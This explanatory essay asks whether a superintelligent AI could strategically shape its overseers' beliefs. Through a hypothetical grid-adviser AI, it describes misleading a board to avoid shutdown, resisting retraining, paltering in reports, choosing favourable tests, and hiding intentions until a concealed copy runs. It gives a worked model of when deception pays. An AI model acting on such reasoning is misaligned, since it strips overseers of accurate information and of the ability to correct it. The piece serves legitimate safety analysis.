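# Could a superintelligent AI strategically shape human beliefs, and could we detect it?

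## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems change what people believe every day, mostly in ordinary ways, such as when someone asks a question and learns the answer. Strategic influence means changing a belief because the change serves the influencer's own goal. Researchers worry about it most in connection with superintelligence, a still hypothetical AI far more capable than any human. The people supervising such a system would rely on it for much of what they knew, including much of what they knew about the system itself.

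Suppose an AI advises the operator of a national electricity grid. Once a year, a board of five people decides whether to renew the AI or switch it off. These five are its overseers, the people responsible for checking, correcting or stopping it. They read incident reports that the AI drafted and test results from software that it helped to repair. Some of them talk to it most days and have come to like it. The AI has no vote, but it influences nearly everything the board bases its decision on. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran contests between chatbots and skilled human persuaders. One danger they name in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* is that an AI with the wrong objectives could sway the people whose job is to audit it.

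The case raises four questions. Would the adviser want to shape what the board believes? Could it do so, given that the board knows what the adviser is and may be wary? Would anyone notice, at the time or later? And could the board, or the company that built the adviser, prevent it?

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. An adviser might have strong reasons to seek renewal but be a poor persuader, or it might persuade very well but have no stake in the vote. The board might discover the influence but have no remedy because the grid can no longer run without the adviser. It might also prevent influence it could not have detected, for example by having people write the incident reports. An experiment in which chatbots persuade well is therefore evidence about their ability, but not evidence that any chatbot has its own reason to persuade.

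A system that becomes better at influencing people can also develop a motive to do so. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that a system with little power over people will rarely gain anything by trying to change them. A system that can influence them easily often will gain, because its rewards tend to depend on what people do.

### Superintelligence, agents and goals

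In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills. A system that meets this definition is better with people than any human, so the dispute about ability is over how much even the best possible persuader could sway a person who has settled views, little time and friends to consult.

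An agent is a system that chooses its actions because of their expected effect on a goal. Carroll and colleagues repeat a rough test from earlier work by Kenton and co-authors, which is to change how a system's actions affect the world and see whether its behaviour adapts. A recorded station announcement fails, since it would go on announcing trains after the line had closed. A chess program that can take in new rules passes, because it starts giving its queen away if told that losing the queen now wins the game. The grid adviser could be tested by making its renewal automatic. If its reports were reassuring in order to win votes, they should then become less reassuring. An agent in this sense doesn't need an inner life, and saying that it "wants" something is shorthand for how it selects actions.

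A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues as a means. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) observes that people have no drive to file tax returns, but do so to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals. He also imagines an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. This AI need not value survival for its own sake, but it would still have a reason to survive, because it can't finish counting if someone switches it off. The grid adviser could likewise value the board's good opinion as a means to its final goal, without any malice towards the board or desire for power.

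A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number between 0 and 1. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone who is 80% confident in a claim has a credence of 0.8 in it. A person's credence before new evidence is the prior, and the credence after it is the posterior. Suppose a board member votes to renew whenever her credence that the adviser is safe reaches 0.9. A report that raises it from 0.88 to 0.91 changes her vote, but one that raises it from 0.3 to 0.8 does not, even though that change is much larger. The size of a change in belief is therefore a poor guide to its consequences unless we also know the person's prior and which decision depends on the belief.

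### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is changing what people believe or do by communicating with them, whether or not the means are fair. An adviser persuades by fair means when it shows the board how its forecasts cut blackouts by a third, hands over the data and invites a check. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) use the word in this broad sense in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reserves it for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. The broad sense fits the experiments better, since most of them measure whether people changed their minds, not whether the means were fair.

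Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgment. Suppose one board member's mother depends on a ventilator at home. An hour before the vote, the adviser brings up what a power cut does to ventilators, even though the vote won't affect the risk of a power cut. The board member then votes out of fear when the decision should rest on evidence.

Philosophers have no agreed definition beyond this. The accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) mostly treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure that stops short of coercion, and each account misses clear cases. For example, requiring manipulation to be hidden excludes nagging and guilt trips, which the target can hardly fail to notice. Innocent influence can also be hard to tell from manipulation. Patients may be more likely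 to choose an operation with a 90% survival rate than the same operation with a 10% fatality rate, and a surgeon has to put one of the two figures first. A manipulation detector would face the same difficulty, since no single feature separates manipulation from honest emphasis.

Deception is causing a false belief on purpose. The simplest way is to make a false statement, as when the adviser reports no incidents in a year that had two. True statements can also deceive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives an example in which John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino that week. Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went out with him the night before. Philosophers call such an answer a palter. Mary has not lied, on the usual definition of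 lying, but if her answer leads John to believe that she hasn't seen Valentino, she has deceived him.

The same thing is easy to do in a report. Suppose the adviser writes that it has passed all forty tests since June, but leaves out that it failed three in May and that the tests then became easier. Every sentence in the report would be true, yet the board would reach the wrong answer by reasoning correctly from them. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), which classifies deception by language models (the text-producing systems behind chatbots), separates fabrication, or making up false content, from omission and from "pragmatic distortion", which means misleading with true statements through framing or emphasis. Selection can also start before the report is written. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026) includes choosing which true facts to obtain in its list of persuasive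 methods. An adviser that helps plan its own tests could propose the ones it expects to pass.

### Influence with and without a strategy

A person can mislead by accident. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Similarly, an AI has unintended influence when it changes beliefs without aiming to. One source of this influence is a lean, a tendency to favour one defensible answer over another. Experts might be divided between gas plants and batteries, while the grid adviser recommends gas nine times in ten because of the texts it learned from. Everyone who consults it would then drift towards gas without anyone having planned it.

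Influence is strategic when the system acts in order to change a belief. Carroll and colleagues discuss several ways to make this definition precise. One, from their co-author Ashton, has four conditions: the system could have acted differently, it can observe whether the result occurs, it foresees that its action will cause the result, and it benefits from the result. All four could hold in the example of the grid adviser and the vote. But they are hard to check, because the third and fourth depend on the system's understanding of the world and its goals, and we can't observe either in a language model.

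An AI system can influence people in ways that are neither accidental nor planned. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender system, the kind of program that picks the next video, whose training rewards it for holding people's attention. Such a system could learn to draw viewers into long series that they finish only because they have already spent hours watching. The system may have nothing resembling a plan, but the pattern is not accidental, because training favoured it for its effect on people. Linch calls this "metastrategic" persuasion and puts sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they like to hear, in the same class. Whether the influence is planned may hardly matter to the person whose beliefs change, but it matters a lot to anyone trying to stop it, because a system with a plan may hide it or switch to another when overseers intervene, while a system with only a learned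 habit will do neither.

### The routes by which an AI can shape beliefs

Researchers know most about persuasion in a single conversation. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on political attitudes, strangers exchanged typed messages for a median of 14 minutes. A long relationship gives the persuader time to learn what moves a particular person and to earn trust that it can use later. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective, and that their experiments did not include such relationships. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) counts relationship-building as a separate persuasive skill.

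An AI can also influence people through the work it does for them. People who ask for a summary, a shortlist or a repaired piece of code don't expect the AI to persuade them of anything. A real case resembles that of the grid adviser. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a forum post about the AI company Anthropic's safety documentation, reports that the company's staff used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was evaluating that same model, because they were short of time. Anthropic acknowledged the risk that a model with bad aims could affect the measurement of its own abilities in this way.

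Hackenburg and colleagues report that political campaigns already send billions of text messages each election cycle. Some campaigns and covert influence operations now reportedly use AI to continue the conversation when people reply, so they no longer have to choose between sending one fixed message to millions of people and having a proper conversation with a few.

The remaining route changes what people think others believe. In Linch's example, a general who becomes convinced that all the other generals support a coup may join it, and if every general is convinced in the same way, the belief becomes true. No general has to change his mind about whether the coup is a good idea. The grid adviser could privately tell each of the five board members that the other four had already decided to renew.

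There is much more evidence on some of these routes than on others. As Linch observes, laboratory results mostly concern attitude change within one text conversation. Of these routes, that is probably the least like the position of an adviser that has worked with its overseers for years.

### How an experiment measures a change of belief

The political experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues follow the usual method. Each participant reads a statement about British policy and rates their agreement with it from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns them to talk with an AI that argues for the statement, a human who does the same, or, in the control group, an AI that chats about a nonpolitical topic. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again, and the researchers compare the groups' averages.

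Random assignment matters because people who choose to discuss politics with a chatbot may differ from people who do not. It makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a difference between them at the end can be attributed to the conversation. People also often give a slightly different number when asked the same question twice, and the control group accounts for this.

Researchers report the gap in percentage points. If average agreement ends at 61 in the AI group and 50 in the control group, the effect is 11 points. Simon illustrates a shift of about ten points with a man mildly opposed to beer who chats with the barman and leaves lukewarm about it, still preferring wine. An average effect of ten points could come from everyone moving by ten, or from a fifth of the people moving by fifty while the rest stayed put, so it does not mean that a tenth of the people changed sides.

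Other studies report effects in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely a group's answers spread around their average. If the answers follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. Dividing an effect by the standard deviation lets us compare studies that used different scales. If the standard deviation is 25 points, a shift of 5 points is 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to ahead of about 58% of it.

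The measured effect of a persuader depends on what the control group did. Akbulut and colleagues also had people rate their beliefs from 0 to 100 before and after, but their control group read information cards that favoured one side. They therefore measured what a conversation with an AI adds to one-sided reading, while Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect of the whole conversation. The same chatbot would probably look weaker by Akbulut and colleagues' method. A shift in the ratings also can't be used to tell whether the means were fair, so Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative tactics separately. Finally, the method needs a second group of people who did not meet the persuader, and the grid adviser's case has no such group because there is only one board.

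### Four positions

Writers on the subject hold four main positions, and because these answer different parts of the question, a person can hold more than one.

Linch and others expect a superintelligent AI to shape human beliefs strategically. They argue that AI can become far more persuasive than the best humans, and they infer a motive from two of Bostrom's theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and the instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental goals. Sceptics about the motive reply that nobody has shown that the AI systems people actually build would have lasting goals of their own for such influence to serve. Simon and others think human beliefs are hard to change at scale, because winning people's attention is difficult and shifting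 a view they already hold is harder still. Others, who share Carroll and colleagues' concern about manipulation that no designer intended, think it may not matter whether an AI has a strategy, since training on human text and human approval can produce a great deal of influence in systems that never plan any.

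## The case that a superintelligence would try to shape beliefs and would succeed

Writers who expect a superintelligence to shape human beliefs seldom set out the whole argument in one place. Taken together, their works suggest six premises:

1. AI ability does not stop at the human level, so developers can build a superintelligence.
2. A superintelligence will be an agent that pursues goals over long periods.
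3. Its final goals could be almost anything, and developers cannot yet make sure that it has the ones they intended.
4. Almost any final goal gives an agent reasons to stay in operation, keep its goals unchanged and gather resources.
5. People can stop, change or fund the agent, and what they believe affects which of these they do.
6. A superintelligence would be far better than any human at changing those beliefs, and good at avoiding discovery.

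If all six premises are true, a superintelligence would have both a motive and the means to shape what people believe. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues for the first three. Its authors write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligence as an extinction threat to humanity. They think such a system would very likely be goal-oriented and have the wrong goals. The philosophical support for the premises about goals is older and comes mostly from Bostrom.

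### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence at almost any level "could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal". If so, a very intelligent machine need not be wise or kind. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent could have all these skills and still lack the faculty, if there is one, that lets people see what is morally right. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. His preference looks irrational, but he could plan brilliantly to satisfy it.

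The thesis holds only "in principle," so a combination of intelligence and goal can be logically possible and still be hard to build. It also gives no probability that a real system will have strange goals. Bostrom allows exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and can modify itself, which might not stay intelligent for long. He thinks designers might manage to build a superintelligence that values human welfare, but that it would probably be easier to build one that cares only about the digits of pi. The thesis therefore means we can't assume that intelligence brings good values with it, but it doesn't show that any particular AI would have goals that conflict with ours.

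Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain instrumental goals raise an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He discusses five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. An agent has reason to protect its final goals because a later version with other goals would stop working towards the present ones. For software, protecting goals may matter more than survival, since a program can leave exact copies behind. If a copy of the grid adviser were running elsewhere, the adviser might care little about a shutdown but a great deal about a plan to retrain every copy.

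Bostrom qualifies this thesis too. He applies it to many agents, not all, and his argument for self-preservation covers only goals that extend some way into the future. An agent with equally powerful rivals may find that gathering more resources isn't worth it. An agent may even have reason to change its own final goals. For example, if it needs partners to trust it, it could make keeping its promises a final goal and let them verify the change. Even if we know a superintelligence's instrumental reasons, we may be unable to predict its behaviour, because it could act on them in ways that no human has thought of.

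### From staying in operation to shaping beliefs

None of Bostrom's five instrumental goals is about persuasion. He comes closest when he writes that an agent may have reason to eliminate potential threats to itself and its goals, and adds in a note that human beings might be such threats. He leaves the link to persuasion implicit. An agent's success depends on whether it keeps running, with its goals intact and the resources it needs. For the grid adviser, people decide all of this, based partly on what they believe about its safety, its usefulness and the alternatives. Changing those beliefs changes the adviser's chance of success, and an agent by definition chooses its actions for such effects. This applies to money as much as to survival, since an adviser that would benefit from more computers has a reason to care what the board thinks more computers would achieve.

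In *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a superintelligence to try to keep people from becoming suspicious. It would avoid giving any sign that might lead people to shut it down, or even unsettle them, at least until it had a copy running where those people couldn't see it. They also imagine it hiring people for small, innocent-looking tasks, with none of them aware of the others. On this view, the AI needs to manage human beliefs only for a while. It would prefer fast plans in which other agents make few decisions, so once it had its own factories and power supply, it would have little reason to care what anyone thought. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore dismiss a scenario in which an AI spends a century persuading humanity to stop having children.

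The adviser can have a reason to care what the board believes without having a reason to mislead it. If the adviser is safe and useful, it can win renewal by telling the truth and offering proof. It has a reason to mislead the board only if a board that understood the situation might do something that would set back the adviser's goal.

### When misleading the overseers pays

Suppose the grid adviser achieves its goal with probability 0.9 if the board keeps it running, and fails if the board shuts it down. A well-informed board would shut it down with probability 0.4, perhaps because the adviser's goal is not quite what the board wants. A misled board would do so with probability 0.1.

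An honest adviser stays on with probability 0.6, so its chance of success is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. An adviser that successfully misleads the board stays on with probability 0.9, so its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

If the board discovers the influence with probability *d*, and discovery means certain shutdown, the misleading adviser's chance of success falls to (1 − *d*) × 0.81. This exceeds the honest adviser's 0.54 only if *d* is below one third. The adviser does better by misleading the board at a 20% risk of discovery (0.65 against 0.54), but by being honest at a 40% risk (0.54 against 0.49).

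The adviser's competence makes no difference to this threshold, because the 0.9 for success multiplies both sides of the comparison. The two shutdown probabilities determine it. If *h* is the chance that a well-informed board shuts the adviser down and *m* is the chance that a misled board does, the threshold is (*h* − *m*) / (1 − *m*). With *m* fixed at 0.1, it varies like this:

| Chance that a well-informed board shuts the adviser down | Honest adviser's chance of success | Misleading pays if the risk of discovery is below |
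|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0 (it never pays) |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.89 |

An adviser has nothing to gain by misleading people who would be happy to keep it if they were informed, but it should accept almost any risk to mislead them if they would otherwise almost certainly switch it off.

This result depends on several assumptions, including that discovery always leads to shutdown. If the grid can hardly run without the adviser, the board might shut the adviser down only half the time after catching it. The adviser would then gain by misleading the board whenever the risk of discovery was below three quarters. A good detector can therefore fail to deter the adviser if discovery often doesn't lead to shutdown.

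The example also assumes that influence works whenever the board fails to discover it. Suppose instead that an attempt can fail unnoticed, leaving the board as likely to shut the adviser down as if it had been honest. The adviser then does better by misleading the board than by being honest whenever success is more than twice as likely as discovery. A clumsy persuader with a one in ten chance of success would need a risk of discovery below one in twenty, but a skilled one could benefit even at a much higher risk. This puts numbers on Carroll and colleagues' point that a system can acquire a motive to influence people by becoming better at it.

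The adviser has more reason to mislead the board the worse a shutdown would be for its goal. If another system would achieve the goal with probability 0.8 after a shutdown, misleading the board raises the chance of success only from 0.86 to 0.89. The threshold is still one third, but a gain this small would be outweighed if misleading the board took some effort or if the adviser valued honesty even slightly for its own sake.

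Finally, the adviser in the example knows the odds and has only two options. A real adviser might misjudge the board. It could also take a third option and fix whatever a well-informed board would object to. That would be easy if the board objected to slow forecasts. But if the board objected to the adviser's final goal, the adviser would have to give up that goal, and by Bostrom's argument about protecting final goals, it would have a reason not to.

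### How good a persuader the argument needs

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) counts social manipulation among six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, the others are improving its own intelligence, strategy, hacking, technology research and making money. The AI would use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and steer people towards the actions it wanted. Bostrom calls a skill a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation.

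His takeover scenario begins with researchers building an AI that helps to improve itself. The AI then takes over most of that work, and its intelligence grows explosively. Next it prepares in secret, pretending to be nice and escaping human control if it needs to, and then it acts openly against any opposition. Human beliefs matter most during the secret preparation, when people could still interfere if they knew what was going on. The AI doesn't need social skills at the start, because if it is good enough at AI research, it could build them for itself. So a test showing that today's version persuades badly would offer little reassurance about its successors.

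The grid adviser has only five people to win over, so it needs far less than a superpower. Linch, writing in December 2026, also uses a lower bar. Linch ranks human persuaders in tiers, from the median person through the median professional to the best in the world, such as Bill Clinton in politics and Zhou Enlai in diplomacy. An AI counts as superhuman if it is meaningfully better than the best on several important dimensions. It doesn't need "cognitive exploits", meaning inputs that hijack a mind as malicious code hijacks a program, or arguments that nobody can resist. It could still fail to persuade many people, as Clinton did.

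Linch believes that AI can become much more persuasive than the most persuasive humans and is reasonably likely to do so in the near future, though not necessarily before AI can do all AI research by itself. In an October 2023 post, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted superhuman persuasion "well before" superhuman general intelligence. Tadepalli (2026) quotes this prediction in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, but doubts that AI's success at persuading people in studies carries over to the real world.

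An AI might surpass human persuaders without using any tricks. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, points out that the easiest way to get someone to do something is to find an action that is in their interest and show them the evidence. A good persuader looks for actions that benefit both sides, much as a trader profits by bringing buyers and sellers together. The grid adviser might find a maintenance plan that saves a tenth of the budget and also makes the adviser harder to replace. The board could check every figure and would be right to accept the plan. Binder treats this honest method as a lower bound on how persuasive an AI could be, and thinks it would probably be well above human level for sufficiently intelligent models.

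The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* also argues against picturing the AI as a salesman. It predicts that trusting the AI will usually be in people's interest, so the question is whether they will notice when it tells them something wrong. A board that has received a thousand accurate forecasts from an AI adviser has good reason to believe the next report, even if the adviser has slanted it.

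### The advantages claimed for an AI

A superintelligence's simplest advantage would be the time it could spend with each person. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that persuasion today is limited mostly by a shortage of hours of personal attention. Friends and partners probably affect people's views much more than strangers do, but no human can be a close friend to a million people. An AI could be, so it might have a very large effect on opinion even if it were no more persuasive per hour than a human. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, also expect ongoing relationships with users to make AI systems more persuasive.

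Bostrom observes that advanced software agents could also duplicate themselves exactly, and might swap memories and download skills. Five copies of the adviser could each spend the whole week with a different board member and share everything they learned, while a human lobbyist would have to divide the week among all five members and would forget some of what they told her.

Speed is the advantage with the most direct evidence. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) attributes the AI's lead over expert persuaders to its ability to deliver more information quickly. Coached experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length.

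The case for practice and personal data is more speculative. In the forum discussion *Slightly super persuasion will do*, one participant suggests that an AI with an accurate model of a listener could test many arguments on the model and use the one that worked best. Persuasion would then be a search problem, which computers are good at. The adviser could build such models of its five board members from years of conversations. But nobody knows how accurate a model would have to be, and people may not react to the hundredth argument as they did to the first.

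Bensinger and colleagues use the board game Go to show how quickly AI can surpass the best humans once it gets close to their level. In about a year, AI went from never having beaten even the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. But a Go program can practice against itself without limit, and the rules determine who won each game. An AI learning persuasion from real people has to wait to see whether they changed their minds. Another participant in the forum discussion cites this slow feedback as a reason for doubt. Go is therefore better evidence that human ability is not a natural limit than that AI will quickly surpass it in persuasion.

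An AI could also make up for its weaknesses by working through people. One participant in the same discussion pictures an AI that is likeable but not especially clever, which wins the loyalty of a few talented people and coordinates them. They might improve its abilities, introduce it to a politician who dislikes computers, or discredit its critics. Each would trust the others because they all trusted the AI. In the grid case, a respected engineer who believed in the adviser could probably do more for it at a board meeting than it could do for itself.

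### The AI-box games

Before chatbots could argue well, Yudkowsky used role-play to try to test whether a superintelligence could shape people's beliefs. People had proposed keeping a superintelligence in a "box", a sealed computer that could communicate only with its makers, until they were convinced it was safe. Yudkowsky replied that it would persuade someone to let it out. When people said that nothing could persuade them, he offered a bet. He would play the AI in a private online chat lasting at least two hours, and would pay the other player, the gatekeeper, for keeping him in. He played Nathan Russell for $10 in March 2002 and David McFadzean for $20 that July, and both let him out. He later played three more games for higher stakes, winning the first and losing the other two.

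Yudkowsky ruled out bribing the gatekeepers with real money or tricking them into accidentally typing the words that would release him. They had to choose to let him out, and they were free to refuse for any reason or none. That makes the wins surprising, but Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The players kept their conversations secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the gatekeepers gave in to an argument, to emotional pressure or to a wish to make people take AI risk seriously. There were only five games, and others have done worse playing the AI. *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* describes a loss to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting.

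The games also differ from a real case, in some ways that would make persuasion easier and others that would make it harder. A superintelligence should be a better persuader than Yudkowsky, but his gatekeepers knew that opening an imaginary box would hurt nobody. Under the rules he wrote down after the second game, a gatekeeper may not consult friends, and one who asks for a week to think can be told at once that the week has passed. The grid board would have time to think and colleagues to consult. Yudkowsky suggests that others try a variant with a committee of gatekeepers, which would be closer to the board's situation.

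The games do show that being unable to imagine a persuasive argument is poor evidence that there isn't one, though people often rely on it. The first two gatekeepers had both said they could not imagine what would change their minds, and both changed their minds after one conversation.

### The premises an opponent can deny

A superintelligence would have this motive only if it were an agent with lasting goals, and critics of instrumental convergence deny that anyone has shown this of the systems that companies actually build. An opponent can also accept that it would have lasting goals but deny that they would conflict with what people want. If developers gave a superintelligence goals that well-informed people approved of, it would be in the top row of the table, where misleading them never helps it achieve its goals. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI could care deeply about people,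 which is why they say that dangerous instrumental goals are useful for "almost" any final goal. They disagree with more hopeful writers about whether developers can build such an AI with current methods.

Decisions depend less on beliefs in some institutions than in others. If a board kept the adviser only if independent engineers measured fewer blackouts, the adviser would have less to gain from being liked. It could still try to influence the engineers, but it would have to reach more people and would be more likely to be discovered.

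The premise about ability has drawn several objections. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom *Superintelligence 8* quotes, argues that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a similar gain in power. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be to us as we are to mice, and Davis asks whether it might instead be as an elephant is to a mouse. A participant in *Slightly super persuasion will do* argues that because persuading others has long helped humans to reproduce, evolution may have left less room for improvement in persuasion than in mathematics. Someone else in that discussion reports a friend's view that society, unlike a computer, notices when someone is exploiting it and pushes back. The reply is that Lenin and Napoleon won power over whole nations anyway, and that an AI could back many ambitious people at once and wait for a crisis to favour one of them.

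A developer might also dispute the premise for a particular system, using a manipulation safety case to show that the system could not mislead its overseers in a given setting. Showing that it would rarely succeed would not be enough. In the version of the example where attempts can fail unnoticed, a persuader that succeeds one time in ten still has reason to try if the board would catch it less than one time in twenty.

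## The case that the motive has not been shown

Several philosophers accept that staying in operation, or being trusted, would help an AI with almost any goal, but they deny that we can infer from this what the AI would do. They argue that nobody has shown a superintelligence would have the motive, not that it would be harmless. Most of them write about power in general. For the grid adviser, the relevant power is control over how the board votes.

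### Useful things and things worth pursuing

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks that writers on AI risk conflate three claims: that power would help with a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad argues that the case for an AI catastrophe depends on the third claim, while the usual statements of instrumental convergence support only the first.

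Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Gallow makes a similar point in *Instrumental Divergence* about what the agent itself would have to give up. Being a billionaire would help Gallow pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money.

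The board's confidence is useful to the grid adviser in the same way, but that doesn't mean the adviser would lie to get it. In the earlier example, an adviser facing a 20% risk of discovery raised its chance of success from 0.54 to 0.65 by misleading the board. If it also cared about honesty, and counted a deception as a loss of 0.15 on the same scale, it would tell the truth.

Thorstad's argument is strongest against predictions of catastrophe, but shaping beliefs requires much less than causing a catastrophe. He admits that he sometimes bends his scruples, and many people who would never rob a bank have told a convenient half-truth to keep a job. An AI's values could be good enough to keep it from seizing control of the world but not from slanting a report to five board members.

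### How badly training would have to fail

Defenders of the risk argument often try to establish a motive by predicting that developers will build misaligned agents, meaning agents with goals people would not want them to have. Thorstad replies that slight misalignment is likely but proves little, since even a system that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned. The argument requires an agent that hardly minds disempowering people, or that values something else so highly that it outweighs the harm.

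Training has sometimes produced the wrong goal. One agent was rewarded when it could see no unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad points out that many such examples depend on very simple systems, and that a modern language model can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research if it were a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

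That conversation is weak evidence about motive, because a model can know the right answer and not act on it. Anthropic (2026) reports that its model Claude Fable 5 rationalised fixing prices in a business test, though it had described the practice as unethical. The grid adviser might likewise explain very well why advisers should be honest and then leave the failed tests out of its report.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

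Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents tend to seek power. The best-known theorem, by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), covers agents that collect rewards over many steps, and it depends on counting the goals that favour each option. In a simplified version, shutdown leads to one outcome and staying on leaves three others open. There are 24 ways to rank the four outcomes from best to worst. Shutdown comes first in only 6, so in the other 18 the agent does better by staying on.

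Thorstad objects that the theorem concerns avoiding shutdown, not disempowering humanity. "Power" in the theorem means the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent might want it to save the whales. This objection matters less for the grid adviser, whose supposed reason for misleading the board is to avoid shutdown.

His other objections do apply. In one, he replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states that an agent can move between but never leave. Each state might be a different way of counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it offers more options than staying at work, and the theorem implies that entering it is the better choice under most goals. Either Dreamland is an easy way to retire dangerous agents, or a sensible agent would ignore the number of states because they are all much alike. In the second case, the number of options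 is a poor guide to behaviour, and we can't infer much from the fact that shutdown offers only one.

Thorstad also denies that counting possible goals tells us how likely an agent is to have them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those values swapped would be a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the options would create many more rankings that favor crime. But this doesn't make Thorstad any more likely to have become a criminal, because his values came from his upbringing and not from a random draw among the rankings. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) makes the same objection to theorems that assume almost nothing about an AI's designers. They describe what might happen if nobody tried to choose good goals, but we want to know what happens when people do try.

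How much this matters depends on how well developers can control what an AI ends up wanting. If they have little control, treating the AI's goals as random may be a fair way to represent our ignorance. Gallow and the philosopher Christian Tarsney each ask what would follow from treating them that way.

### Random goals give biases, not guarantees

Gallow imagines a superintelligence with randomly drawn desires and asks which choices it would probably make. In a single choice between two options, it is equally likely to prefer either. An adviser with random desires, choosing once between an honest report and a misleading one, would therefore prefer honesty half the time. The result was different in the earlier example because that adviser had a goal it could achieve only by staying in operation. Random desires can include a desire that a shutdown would satisfy, or a desire to tell the truth.

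When there are more options or more steps, Gallow finds three biases. One is towards options that leave less to chance. An option that leads almost certainly to one outcome is worth about as much as that outcome, which may be a great deal or very little, while the value of an option with many possible outcomes tends towards the average. The more certain option is therefore more often the best available, and also more often the worst. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the agent chooses the most certain of three options 38% of the time and the least certain 29% of the time. This bias could lead the adviser to deceive the board, because a misled board may be easier to predict, or to avoid deceiving it, because the risk of discovery adds uncertainty.

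Another bias favours keeping one's present desires. Suppose that retraining would make the adviser always recommend gas plants. If it already prefers gas, it loses nothing by being retrained, but if it prefers batteries, it has a reason to resist. If its desires are random, resisting is on average the better choice. Gallow considers keeping one's desires the most plausible of Bostrom's convergent goals, so the adviser is more likely to have a motive to influence the board when the board plans to retrain it than when it makes most other decisions.

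The last bias is towards having more choices later, for much the same reason that shutdown came first in only 6 of the 24 rankings. Gallow warns against equating this with self-preservation. A game might end when the player takes a safe option, but offer another choice each time the player survives a round of Russian roulette. An agent with this bias would be more likely to pull the trigger. Similarly, the adviser might prefer confessing a fault to winning a quiet renewal, because the confession would open an inquiry with many decisions to make.

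One outcome can also be more likely than another and still be unlikely. For example, people asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. Gallow concludes that the three biases give only weak support to Bostrom's prediction that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence.

One of Gallow's assumptions favours this conclusion. He assumes that how much an agent values one outcome is independent of how much it values any other. But real agents tend to value similar outcomes similarly. An AI adviser that wants few blackouts in March presumably wants few in April too, and it can't prevent blackouts in either month if it is switched off in February. Goals like these could give an agent a much stronger reason to stay in operation than Gallow's random ones do.

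### When power predicts behaviour

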